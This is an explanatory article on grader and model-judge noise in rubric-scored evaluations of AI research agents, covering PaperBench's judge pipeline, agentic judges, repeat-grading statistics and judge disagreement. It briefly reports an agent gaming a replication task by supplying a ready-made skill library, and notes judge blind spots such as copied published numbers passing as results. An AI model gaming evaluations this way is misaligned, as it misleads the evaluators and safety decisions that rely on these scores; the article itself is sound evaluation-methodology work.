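# Grader and model-judge noise in rubric-scored research evaluations

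## How a research submission becomes a rubric score

A rubric-scored research evaluation measures how well an AI system does research by giving it a research task and grading the result against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. The system is an agent, a language model with tools and instructions that let it write code, run experiments and read files for hours at a time. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the output to be graded (code, logs, result files, sometimes a paper) is the submission. Each requirement that gets its own verdict is a criterion. A second language model, the judge, usually gives the verdicts.

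These scores can inform safety decisions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) proposes its benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A score used this way should reflect the agent's work, but it also depends on the judge, which can overlook a file, misread a requirement or grade the same submission differently a second time.

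### Why research needs a judge

Many AI benchmarks need no judge, because a short script can check the numerical answer to a maths problem or run a set of tests on a program. A replication of a research paper is much harder to score with a script. One agent may put the whole method in a single file while another spreads it over twenty, and both may get numbers slightly different from the published ones because training a model involves chance.

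Comparing only the final result does not solve the problem, because an agent can reproduce a plot without replicating the study behind it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task on Voyager, a game-playing agent that learns skills by exploring and then transfers them to new tasks. The best attempt by Claude, Anthropic's model, supplied a ready-made library of skills, so the learning that the figure was meant to measure never took place. Conversely, an agent with little computing power may run an honest small-scale version that tests the same claim, even though its numbers look nothing like the original's.

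Open-ended research lacks even a published result to compare a submission with. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that a question nobody has answered has no reference answer. About half of the paper's tasks are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. In these tasks, the agent has to decide which experiment would settle the question, and there is no single number to maximise.

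Human experts can grade such work, but it is slow and expensive. Starace and colleagues found that one submission took an expert tens of hours. Their cost comparison assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, against about $66 for their automated judge. At 12 hours each, grading all 646 of their runs by hand would have taken 7,752 hours, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Studies that rely on experts stay small. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covered two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote them review the agents' attempts.

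### PaperBench, from paper to total

PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric.

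The agent receives the paper and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's author. It does not see the rubric and may not consult the authors' code. It must submit a repository containing a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs every experiment. When the agent's run ends, the evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine and execute the script there. Only the output of this execution counts as a result, so numbers left over from the agent's own session earn no credit by themselves.

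Starace and colleagues sort the criteria into three types. A Code Development criterion concerns whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of, for example, the evaluation on a named test set. An Execution criterion concerns what happened when the script ran, such as whether that evaluation ran for every configuration and saved its scores. A Result Match criterion concerns the finding, for example that removing one term from the method lowers the average score in every setup. Result Match criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but they are hard to meet, so the other two types give partial credit. Code Development criteria alone would not be enough, because nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. A submission that lacks the script scores zero on every Execution and Result Match criterion.

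Each criterion gets a verdict of 1 (met) or 0 (unmet). The criteria are the leaves of a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the root. For example, the rubric for an invented paper about a new optimiser (an algorithm for training neural networks) has two branches, "method implemented" with weight 3 and "comparison reproduced" with weight 2.

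| Branch | Criterion | Type | Weight in branch | Share of total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | Update rule matches the paper | Code Development | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| Method (3) | Learning-rate schedule matches the paper | Code Development | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Comparison (2) | Code trains both optimisers on the same data | Code Development | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Comparison (2) | Both trainings ran and saved their losses | Execution | 1 | 10% | 1 |
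| Comparison (2) | New optimiser wins on every dataset | Result Match | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The method branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3. The comparison branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1/2. The root then gets (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2) / 5 = 0.6, a replication score of 60%. Multiplying the weights along each path gives the same answer more directly. The update rule, for example, carries 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of the total, and the score is the sum

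$$S = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a criterion's share of the total and $v_i$ its verdict. A wrong verdict on the update rule would therefore cost 40 points and a wrong verdict on the training code 10.

### How the judge reaches one verdict

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, grades each criterion separately. In the main experiments it ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. For each criterion, it selects files, reads them alongside the paper, reasons to a verdict and passes the answer on for parsing.

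Selection begins with a filter on file types. For Code Development and Execution criteria, the filter keeps source code, documentation and configuration files. For Result Match, it keeps documentation and text tables that changed after the reproduction script started. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the model receives all of them. Otherwise, it ranks the file names by relevance to the criterion and receives at most the top ten files.

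Ranking files by name can miss important code, such as a crucial function in a file called `utils_old.py`. The prompt states that the model has received all the files and should treat anything missing as a failure of the attempt, so a file missed in selection leads to a firm "unmet". For Result Match, the filter excludes images and source code. The model therefore never sees a finding that the submission saves only as an image, and a program that merely writes the paper's published numbers into a new table could look like a successful experiment.

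In the reading step, the model receives the paper, the addenda, the preceding criteria in the tree, the selected files, the script and, except for Code Development, its log. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (words or pieces of words), or just over 100,000 per criterion. The model can easily miss a decisive line in that much text. The wording of a criterion also causes problems. If the new optimiser wins on eleven of twelve datasets, "wins on every dataset" is strictly false, though many experts would call the finding replicated. The agent's instructions allow a reasonable margin of error, but the standard judge prompt sets no margin and calls for strict grading.

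The model next writes out what a correct solution would look like, compares that with the files, and gives a 0 or a 1, even when it is unsure. It cannot run anything, so clean-looking code with a reversed sign may pass and a correct but unusual implementation may fail. Because the model samples its text with some randomness, a borderline criterion can get a different score on a second attempt.

Finally, another model, GPT-4o, reads the written answer, extracts the score and a short explanation, and flags whether the answer contained a valid score. The flag identifies missing scores, but not cases where GPT-4o misreads a long, hedged answer and records the wrong score.

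SimpleJudge grades each criterion separately, and no later step reconciles the verdicts, so it can decide that a comparison never ran and also that its result matched the paper. Starace and colleagues note that the order of the criteria suggests dependencies between them but does not specify which criteria are necessary for which others. They built JudgeEval, a set of submissions with expert verdicts on every criterion, to check the judge as a whole.

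### Judges that inspect the workspace

Two designs from 2026 replace the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that acts as the judge. They differ in how they turn the agent's verdicts into a score.

Replica, the task collection of Falck and colleagues, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task hides one results figure and gives the agent an hour and part of one GPU to reproduce it by running experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task from a short hand-written template. This rubric writer does not see the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim rather than on axis ranges and exact values. The judge, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, then gets ten minutes in the agent's workspace. It has the original figure, the code and its history, and the full record of the run, and it can rerun the code.

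The judge scores five dimensions from 0 to 1: visual match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The total is the average, so scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 give 0.78. To make scoring more consistent, the rubrics describe sample attempts. For a figure about boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, an attempt with larger trees than the paper's would earn about 0.5 for faithfulness. The judge must still decide whether a given attempt deserves 0.5 or 0.7, a difference of 0.04 in the total.

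Lee and colleagues tested whether a submission meets a scientist's standard, and their scoring rule is much stricter. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and must produce a new paper with code and logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness, checks integrity (the paper's claims must trace to work the agent actually did), completeness (all the required files and records are there) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's standard). A submission is valid only if it passes every criterion under all three headings. The agent knows these conditions in advance, unlike the agents in PaperBench and Replica.

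None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. Part of that severity comes from the rule that every criterion under a heading must be met. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule that requires only 90% of them. With the same verdicts, the share of GPT-6 Astra's own submissions that count as complete rises from 7% to 53%. One mistaken "unmet" lowers an average score slightly, but under the all-must-pass rule it fails a submission that deserved to pass. A mistaken "met" changes the outcome under that rule only if nothing else would have failed the submission.

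An agentic judge has an advantage over SimpleJudge because it can open files that a ranking by name would have skipped. But it still has to choose where to look. Given ten minutes, it may rerun the main experiment in one grading and read the write-up and the log in the next, so the evidence it uses can vary between gradings of the same submission.

### Bias, variance and the sources of noise

Suppose experts agree on the verdicts in the table above, so the optimiser submission should score 60%. Judge A grades it repeatedly and returns 50, 60, 70 and 60 equally often. Its average is right, but a single grading may be 10 points off. Judge B returns 80 every time, because it always accepts "wins on most datasets" as meeting the last criterion. A judge's bias is the error that remains after averaging many of its gradings, so Judge B has a bias of 20 points and Judge A has none. The repeat-grading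 variance is the average squared distance of single gradings from their long-run average, and only Judge A has any.

If $b$ is the bias, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $m$ the number of independent gradings in an average, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

For Judge A, the variance is (100 + 0 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50, so averaging four gradings cuts the expected squared error from 50 to 12.5. For Judge B, the expected squared error stays at 20² = 400 however often the evaluator repeats the grading. Yet someone who checks only whether each judge agrees with itself would trust Judge B more. Judge B's leniency would not change a ranking if it added 20 points to every agent's score, but it can reverse the order if it helps only some agents, such as those that write persuasive summaries.

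Noise enters a rubric score in four places, one of which is the agent's run. The same agent may find a working approach in one run and get stuck in another, and Starace and colleagues saw enough variation on single papers to recommend several runs of each. This variation comes from the agent's work, not the judge, but a list of scores from different runs mixes it with the judge's noise.

The grading is another: the same judge, given the same submission again, can return a different score, as Judge A does.

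The score also depends on the choice of judge, which covers the model, its prompt and its tools. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research reports and coding tasks. It found that reliability depends on both the model and the grading procedure, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replications in the social and behavioural sciences, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges and also found that the choice of model could change the scores. A judge's scoring tendencies bias the results when an evaluator uses only that judge, and show up as variance between judges when the evaluator uses several.

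The rubric is the remaining source of noise, and improving the judge does not remove it. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for their papers would have been equally valid, and each would have given a somewhat different total. A rubric can also be plainly wrong. Into the Unknown used a language model to draft the task descriptions and rubrics, and scientists then made 112 edits. One draft criterion for a model of atomic forces required the software setting `bzeroflag=1`. The scientist replaced it with the physical condition behind the setting, that an isolated atom has zero energy. Under the draft criterion, even a perfectly accurate judge would have failed a submission that met this condition another way.

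## How much one judge disagrees with itself

A judge's disagreement with itself is the easiest grading noise to measure. The evaluator grades the same submission again with the same rubric, model and prompt, then compares the verdicts, without needing a human expert. Few papers do this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four state whether they ran their evaluation more than once.

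### Why a second grading differs

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a set of candidates with different probabilities. At a temperature setting of 0 it always chooses the most likely token, but at higher settings it sometimes chooses a less likely one. Two gradings of the same work can therefore diverge at an early phrase, such as "the schedule is close to the paper's" in one and "the schedule differs from the paper's" in the other, and the reasoning that follows in each builds on the phrase already written.

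A model judge's output can still vary slightly between identical runs at temperature 0. Computers round the long sums inside a model, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the other requests the provider is processing at the time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks.

An agentic judge also chooses which files to open. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026), in *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, built a judge that inspects the code and data published with a study, and ran it ten times on each of five packages at temperature 0. Its verdicts were 91.4% consistent across runs. A second model then rated the consistency between pairs of runs from 1 to 4. The written reasoning scored 3.36, but the cited file evidence scored only 2.64, so the judge often reached the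 same verdict from different files. *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, notes that repeating such a grading captures variation in both the evidence found and its interpretation. An evaluator can separate the two by saving the evidence from one grading and asking for new verdicts on it.

These differences matter most for borderline criteria, such as "wins on every dataset" when the optimiser wins on eleven of twelve. If a submission plainly lacks a required training log, the judge will almost always mark that criterion "unmet", however it goes through the files.

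*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows that a judge's instability varies widely between questions. Two OpenAI models each chose the better of two chatbot answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, about 14% of choices differed from the model's most common choice for that question. The median question's rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight questions per model exceeded 20%.

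### Measuring the disagreement

The standard deviation over repeats gives the size of the noise in score points. For $k$ gradings with scores $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k}(x_r - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Scores of 50, 60 and 70 have a standard deviation of 10. Some studies divide by the number of gradings, $k$, instead of $k-1$, which gives 8.2 here and understates the noise when $k$ is small. A few gradings of one submission give only a rough estimate, so it is better to pool the squared deviations over many submissions. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, four gradings each of 52 submissions estimate the standard deviation to within about 6%, and two gradings each of ten submissions to within about 22%. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of judges for investment-banking slides, also cautions that two passes reveal discrepancies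 but a precise estimate requires a larger design.

For met-or-unmet verdicts, evaluators more often report exact agreement, the share of criteria on which all $k$ gradings give the same verdict. If a judge passes a criterion with probability $p$, independent gradings all match with probability

$$p^k + (1-p)^k.$$

If a judge gives its usual verdict on each criterion with probability $p = 0.9$, all its gradings would be expected to agree on 82% of criteria with two gradings, 66% with four and 59% with five, so agreement figures from different numbers of gradings are not comparable. The same figure can describe very different judges. A judge whose four gradings agree on 90% of criteria might give its usual verdict 97.4% of the time on every criterion. Or it might choose its verdict at random on one criterion in nine and always give the same verdict on the rest. A few repeats would almost always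 reveal the first judge's usual verdict, but the second judge has no usual verdict on the criteria it decides at random.

The intraclass correlation sets the noise against the real differences between submissions. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the submissions' long-run average scores and $\sigma^2$ the repeat-grading variance, then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

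Judge A from the earlier example has a repeat-grading variance of 50. On a varied set of submissions with $\sigma_B^2 = 200$, its intraclass correlation is 0.8. On a set of similar submissions with $\sigma_B^2 = 50$, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the judge is no noisier. Yagubyan also had the two models score each answer separately from 1 to 10, and found correlations of 0.58 and 0.77. Those answers were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the low correlations partly reflect how little the answers differed.

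### Four gradings of 52 research submissions

Lee and colleagues ran the most informative repeat-grading study of research work to choose the judge for their unpublished follow-up problems. GPT-6 Astra, in the Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, each graded the same 52 submissions four times. The table gives the share of cases in which all four of a judge's gradings agreed. The overall grade records which condition, if any, stopped the submission: integrity, completeness or sufficiency. The direction-specific rubric lists the scientist's requirements for each follow-up.

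| All four gradings agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the submission passes integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it passes integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it passes all three conditions | 100% | 98.1% |
| One criterion of the direction-specific rubric | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| One criterion of the integrity rubric | 87.6% | 92.7% |

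Claude was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single criteria but much less consistent on whole submissions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the two judges' 95% intervals don't overlap. For the overall grade, the interval is 78.8% to 94.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.1% to 68.0% for Claude. The intervals for the direction-specific criteria are also separate, but there Claude's is higher.

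The all-must-pass rule makes this reversal possible. Suppose one submission, graded on 20 criteria, fails five of them in every grading and gets changing verdicts on three others. Its gradings agree on only 85% of the criteria, yet it fails every time. Another submission passes 19 criteria in every grading and has an even chance of passing the last. Its gradings agree on 95% of the criteria, but the chance that all four gradings give the same overall result is only one in eight.

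Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's changes of verdict fell more often on the criteria that decided whether a submission passed, and GPT-6 Astra's on submissions that were failing anyway. A second study, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 re-graded 30 of the benchmark's submissions and passed 12 on integrity, where GPT-6 Astra had passed six. A judge that finds fewer failures leaves more submissions one verdict away from passing. The counting rule may also contribute, because a change between "failed" and "unresolved" counts as disagreement on a criterion even though neither is a pass.

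The 100% figures for GPT-6 Astra are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. It never passed any of the 52 submissions on both integrity and completeness, so its decisions at that level were always the same. A judge that rejected everything would also agree with itself perfectly on every pass decision. Lee and colleagues sensibly chose GPT-6 Astra because their main result depends on whole-submission decisions, but this kind of test favours strict judges. They separately compared its verdicts with experts' criticisms.

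The judge is similarly consistent on single criteria across the full benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 released gradings, four for each of 135 submissions, and found unanimous verdicts on 90.0% of the criteria. The integrity decision changed between gradings for 11 submissions, or 8%, compared with 13% among the 52. Six of the nine agents never passed the integrity check, and changing one verdict rarely makes a submission with many failures pass. With stronger agents, more submissions would be close to passing, so the judge's decisions would change more often even if it stayed as consistent on single criteria.

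### Other tasks and the temperature setting

Some judges are much more consistent than this. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about codebases five times, and 99.2% of the 510 verdicts were unanimous. *SWE Atlas* attributes the agreement between different judge models to its criteria, which each ask for one self-contained thing. Such criteria probably also help a judge agree with itself. The task is also easier, since checking a written answer for a stated fact takes less searching than tracing a number in a paper to the experiment behind it.

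More reasoning can make a judge less consistent. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge graded 400 code changes against fixed rubrics, five times with reasoning off and five times at medium effort. The verdicts varied less with reasoning off. Longer reasoning gives the model more places to diverge, but it may still produce better verdicts. The experiment did not compare accuracy.

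No comparable study has isolated the effect of temperature on the grading of research submissions, so the best measurements come from essays and chatbot answers. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. The variance from repeat grading was 1,877, which is a standard deviation of about 43 points. It made up 7.8% of the total score variance. When 11 of the models graded a subset of the essays at temperature 0, the repeat variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the model, and only one model became fully repeatable.

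Yagubyan saw the same pattern when lowering the temperature from 1 to 0. GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority choice in an average of 13.3% of trials at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and the model still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to rounding and batching on the provider's side. But the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the changes may be due to the order.

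Temperature 0 makes a score easier to reproduce without making it more accurate. A model that calls a criterion met in 55% of its gradings at temperature 1 may call it met every time at temperature 0, so repeated gradings no longer reveal the uncertainty. In Sunkavalli's study, no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings, so the harsh judges were about as harsh at both.

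The percentages from these short texts do not carry over to research submissions. An essay fits into a single prompt, and Sunkavalli's judges replied in at most 100 tokens with no files to search. A research judge makes many more choices before its verdict, which should increase the variance, and Amougou Mbida and Angermeir's judge was inconsistent even at temperature 0. But the short-text percentages may also overstate the noise in research grading, because Yagubyan picked closely matched answers as a stress test, and an overall essay score depends more on taste than a criterion such as "both trainings ran and saved their losses" does.

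### What repeated gradings buy

Averaging $n$ independent gradings divides the repeat-grading variance by $n$, so the first few repeats help most. In the essay study, averaging three gradings reduces the standard deviation from 43 points to 25, and reducing it below 11 takes 16 gradings.

The gradings must be independent for this to hold. If the errors of any two gradings have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

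$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If the errors in repeated gradings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four gradings removes 37.5% of the error variance, compared with 75% if the errors were independent. Correlation can arise when a judge grades several submissions in one session and carries a standard over from one to the next. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* recommends assigning documents to sessions at random and treating documents graded together as a cluster in the analysis.

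Averaging over tasks reduces the same noise. Anand's error formula divides the repeat-grading variance by the product of the numbers of tasks, judges and repeats. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades long research reports that agents write from sources they look up. Regrading 100 reports produced a standard deviation of about 4.1 points per report, part of which came from a change in the wording of some criteria. The standard deviation of an average over 98 tasks is 0.42 points. With the same noise per report, the average over a 20-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of 0.92 points if each report were graded once, and 0.46 if each were graded four times.

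A judge's average score can be stable even when its verdicts on individual items change. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions with lists as answers, has 9,045 items. Over five regradings, only 86% to 90% of the items kept the same score, yet no model's total moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Research evaluations have far fewer tasks and sometimes reduce each task's score to a pass or a fail, so they benefit more from repeated grading.

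Grading usually takes a modest amount of time and money compared with the agents' work. In Lee and colleagues' study, the agents ran for 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and grading took 63 hours. At the $66 per grading that Starace and colleagues reported, four gradings of one submission would cost $264.

### Majority votes

Many evaluators combine repeats by majority vote instead of averaging, because a vote gives each criterion a clean verdict. But a vote also changes the expected score. Lee and colleagues count a criterion as met if at least three of the four gradings pass it, so a two–two tie fails. If a judge passes a criterion half the time, the 16 possible sequences of four verdicts are equally likely. Four of them contain exactly three passes and one contains four, so the criterion passes with probability 5/16, or about 31%. In general the probability is

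$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4.$$

| Chance of passing one grading | Majority of three | Three of four, ties fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 78% | 65% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

Under the three-of-four rule, a criterion that passes less than about 77% of the time in single gradings is less likely to pass than it would be in one grading. In a weighted score, a 20-point criterion that passes half the time contributes 10 points on average if the evaluator averages the verdicts, but 6.25 under this rule. Scores from one grading and from a four-way vote are therefore not quite on the same scale. The shift was small for Lee and colleagues, with 90 of the 540 separate gradings passing integrity (16.7%), compared with 21 of the 135 submissions after voting (15.6%). An odd number of gradings avoids ties.

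Yagubyan measured how often a judge's vote over a few trials matched its vote over all 50 trials. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials reached 90%, and 11 reached 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. It makes sense to distribute trials unevenly, as Yagubyan recommends, with a few for every item and many more for the unstable ones. If an item still splits evenly after that, the split is worth reporting.

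A majority vote over repeated gradings recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge passes an unmet criterion in 70% of its gradings, a majority of three passes it 78% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single grading. Averaging the gradings instead leaves the expected error unchanged.

### False consistency and consistent errors

Repeat gradings sometimes agree because the judge ran only once. Some services that pass requests on to language models store each response and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again. This response caching saves money in ordinary use, but it hides the variation that a repeat-grading study is meant to measure. When Anand first collected three gradings per item, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte copies, and the measured repeat-grading variance was zero, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

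Anand noticed the cached responses because the study logged an identifier for every response, and the copies had identifiers already in the log. Identical scores alone would not have been enough evidence, since a consistent judge also repeats its scores. Identical explanations are stronger evidence, especially at a temperature above 0, where a model seldom writes the same paragraph twice. An evaluator should turn off response caching and check the identifiers before trusting a variance near zero. Prompt caching does not cause this problem, because it reuses the processing of the input but the model still generates a new answer.

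Even real consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models grade 300 short answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. LLaMA, the more consistent model, scored answers 23 points higher than the humans did on average, compared with 9.5 points higher for Qwen. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap between the models and the humans.

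Those judges are much weaker than the ones in current research evaluations, but a gap also appears in work closer to research. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir labelled their five replication packages by hand and found that the judge matched their labels on 75.4% of criteria, well below its 91.4% consistency with itself. It did worst on qualitative studies and on criteria that apply only under certain conditions. For example, it penalised purely technical datasets for lacking anonymisation, although they contained no data about people, until the researchers rewrote the criterion to specify when it applied.

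## Disagreement between judges and judging set-ups

Two judges can each be consistent when they grade the same work again and still disagree with each other. In the re-grading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many submissions on integrity as GPT-6 Astra had. An evaluator who uses only one judge can't see such a gap. Its effect on the results depends on whether the stricter judge lowers every agent's score equally or lowers some more than others.

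### Severity and interaction

Suppose two judges grade two agents on the same tasks, often enough for repeat-grading noise to average out.

| | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Agent Q | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Average | 55 | 43 | 49 |

Judge D is harsher, averaging 43 against Judge C's 55. A judge's severity is how harsh or lenient it is overall. If the judges differed only in severity, Judge D would score each agent 12 points lower than Judge C does. Agent P would then score 56 under Judge C and 44 under Judge D, Agent Q would score 54 and 42, and P would lead by two points under either judge. In the table, however, P leads by ten points under Judge C and trails by six under Judge D.

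The agent-by-judge interaction is the gap between the actual scores and these severity-only scores. Judge C scores P four points higher and Q four points lower than severity alone would predict, and Judge D does the reverse.

A judge's severity matters when an evaluator compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, a safety policy that covered every agent scoring above 50% would cover P if Judge C graded it, but not if Judge D did. In a ranking, severity cancels out as long as the same judge grades every agent, but not when a leaderboard mixes new agents graded by this year's judge with older ones graded by last year's.

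Judges can differ greatly in severity. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the harshest and most lenient of the 12 judges were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 still correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't change a correlation. Checking these judges only by correlation would therefore miss the largest difference between them.

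### Why more tasks cannot replace a second judge

Anand uses a standard model from educational testing to work out how reliably a benchmark can compare agents. The score that judge $j$ gives agent $a$ on task $t$ in grading $r$ is a sum of separate effects:

$$X_{atjr} = \mu + \nu_a + \nu_t + \nu_j + \nu_{at} + \nu_{aj} + \nu_{tj} + \nu_{atj} + \nu_{r(atj)}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Average of all scores |
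| $\nu_a$ | How far the agent is above or below the average agent |
| $\nu_t$ | How easy or hard the task is |
| $\nu_j$ | The judge's severity |
| $\nu_{at}$ | The agent's particular strength or weakness on this task |
| $\nu_{aj}$ | The judge's tendency to favour or penalise this agent on every task |
| $\nu_{tj}$ | The judge's extra harshness or leniency on this task |
| $\nu_{atj}$ | The judge's reaction to this agent's work on this one task |
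| $\nu_{r(atj)}$ | The change from one grading to the next |

Each effect has a variance, such as $\sigma_a^2$ for the agents and $\sigma_e^2$ for repeat gradings. If every agent does the same tasks and meets the same judges, then $\mu$, $\nu_t$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{tj}$ add the same amount to every agent's average and drop out of the comparison. With $n_t$ tasks, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ gradings by each judge, the remaining error variance is

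$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{at}^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma_{aj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{atj}^2}{n_t n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_j n_r}.$$

Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between agents, $\sigma_a^2 / (\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$. It equals 1 when the final scores differ only because the agents differ.

Now let a single judge grade a growing number of tasks. Three of the four error terms have $n_t$ in the denominator and shrink towards zero. The interaction term $\sigma_{aj}^2$ stays where it is, because a judge that favours an agent does so again on every new task. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

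$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{aj}^2}.$$

For example, the variances might be 40 for agents, 10 for the agent-by-judge interaction, 100 for agent-by-task, 150 for the three-way term and 50 for repeat gradings. With one judge and one grading, reliability is then 0.50 with 10 tasks, 0.67 with 30, 0.75 with 100 and just under 0.80 with 1,000. Adding more tasks can never raise it above 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. Adding a second judge at 30 tasks gives 0.77, which is higher than with one judge and 100 tasks. Having the first judge grade everything twice instead raises reliability only from 0.67 to 0.68.

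If two judges are about equally good, adding the second is better than getting a second grading from the first at the same price, because the number of judges, $n_j$, divides every term that the number of gradings per judge, $n_r$, divides, plus two others. Anand calculated how to spend a fixed number of gradings on a chat benchmark and found that the best design used one grading per judge at every budget. With 120 gradings per agent, the best design had 30 tasks and four judges.

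### How high the ceiling is on chat benchmarks

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers. The prompts came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand had selected because the quality of models' answers varied widely. On the public benchmarks, the 42 agents were 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using one general rubric.

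Six of the judges were current models from two companies. Anand added three more to see how much the choice of judges affects the results: a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind earlier papers used, and a copy of one of the six accessed through another provider. The last two columns show the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, with 30 prompts and three gradings per judge.

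| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine | Ceiling, current six | Judges needed, all nine | Judges needed, current six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

MT-Bench's ceiling with the six current judges is 0.798, so a single judge falls just short of 0.8 no matter how many prompts it grades. The estimates are rough. The 95% interval for MT-Bench runs from 0.68 to 0.87, and the Arena-Hard figures are based on only 17 prompts.

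The choice of judges matters this much because $\sigma_{aj}^2$ describes a group of judges. A weak judge that can't tell a correct proof from a plausible one will rank the agents differently from the other judges, which raises the variance for the whole group. MT-Bench's ceiling was 0.65 without the older judge and 0.69 without the weak one. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the judges behind it. The provider made little difference, so running one model through two providers does not give an evaluator two judges. The variance of the disagreement between the copied judge and its original was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the variance of the disagreement between different current models.

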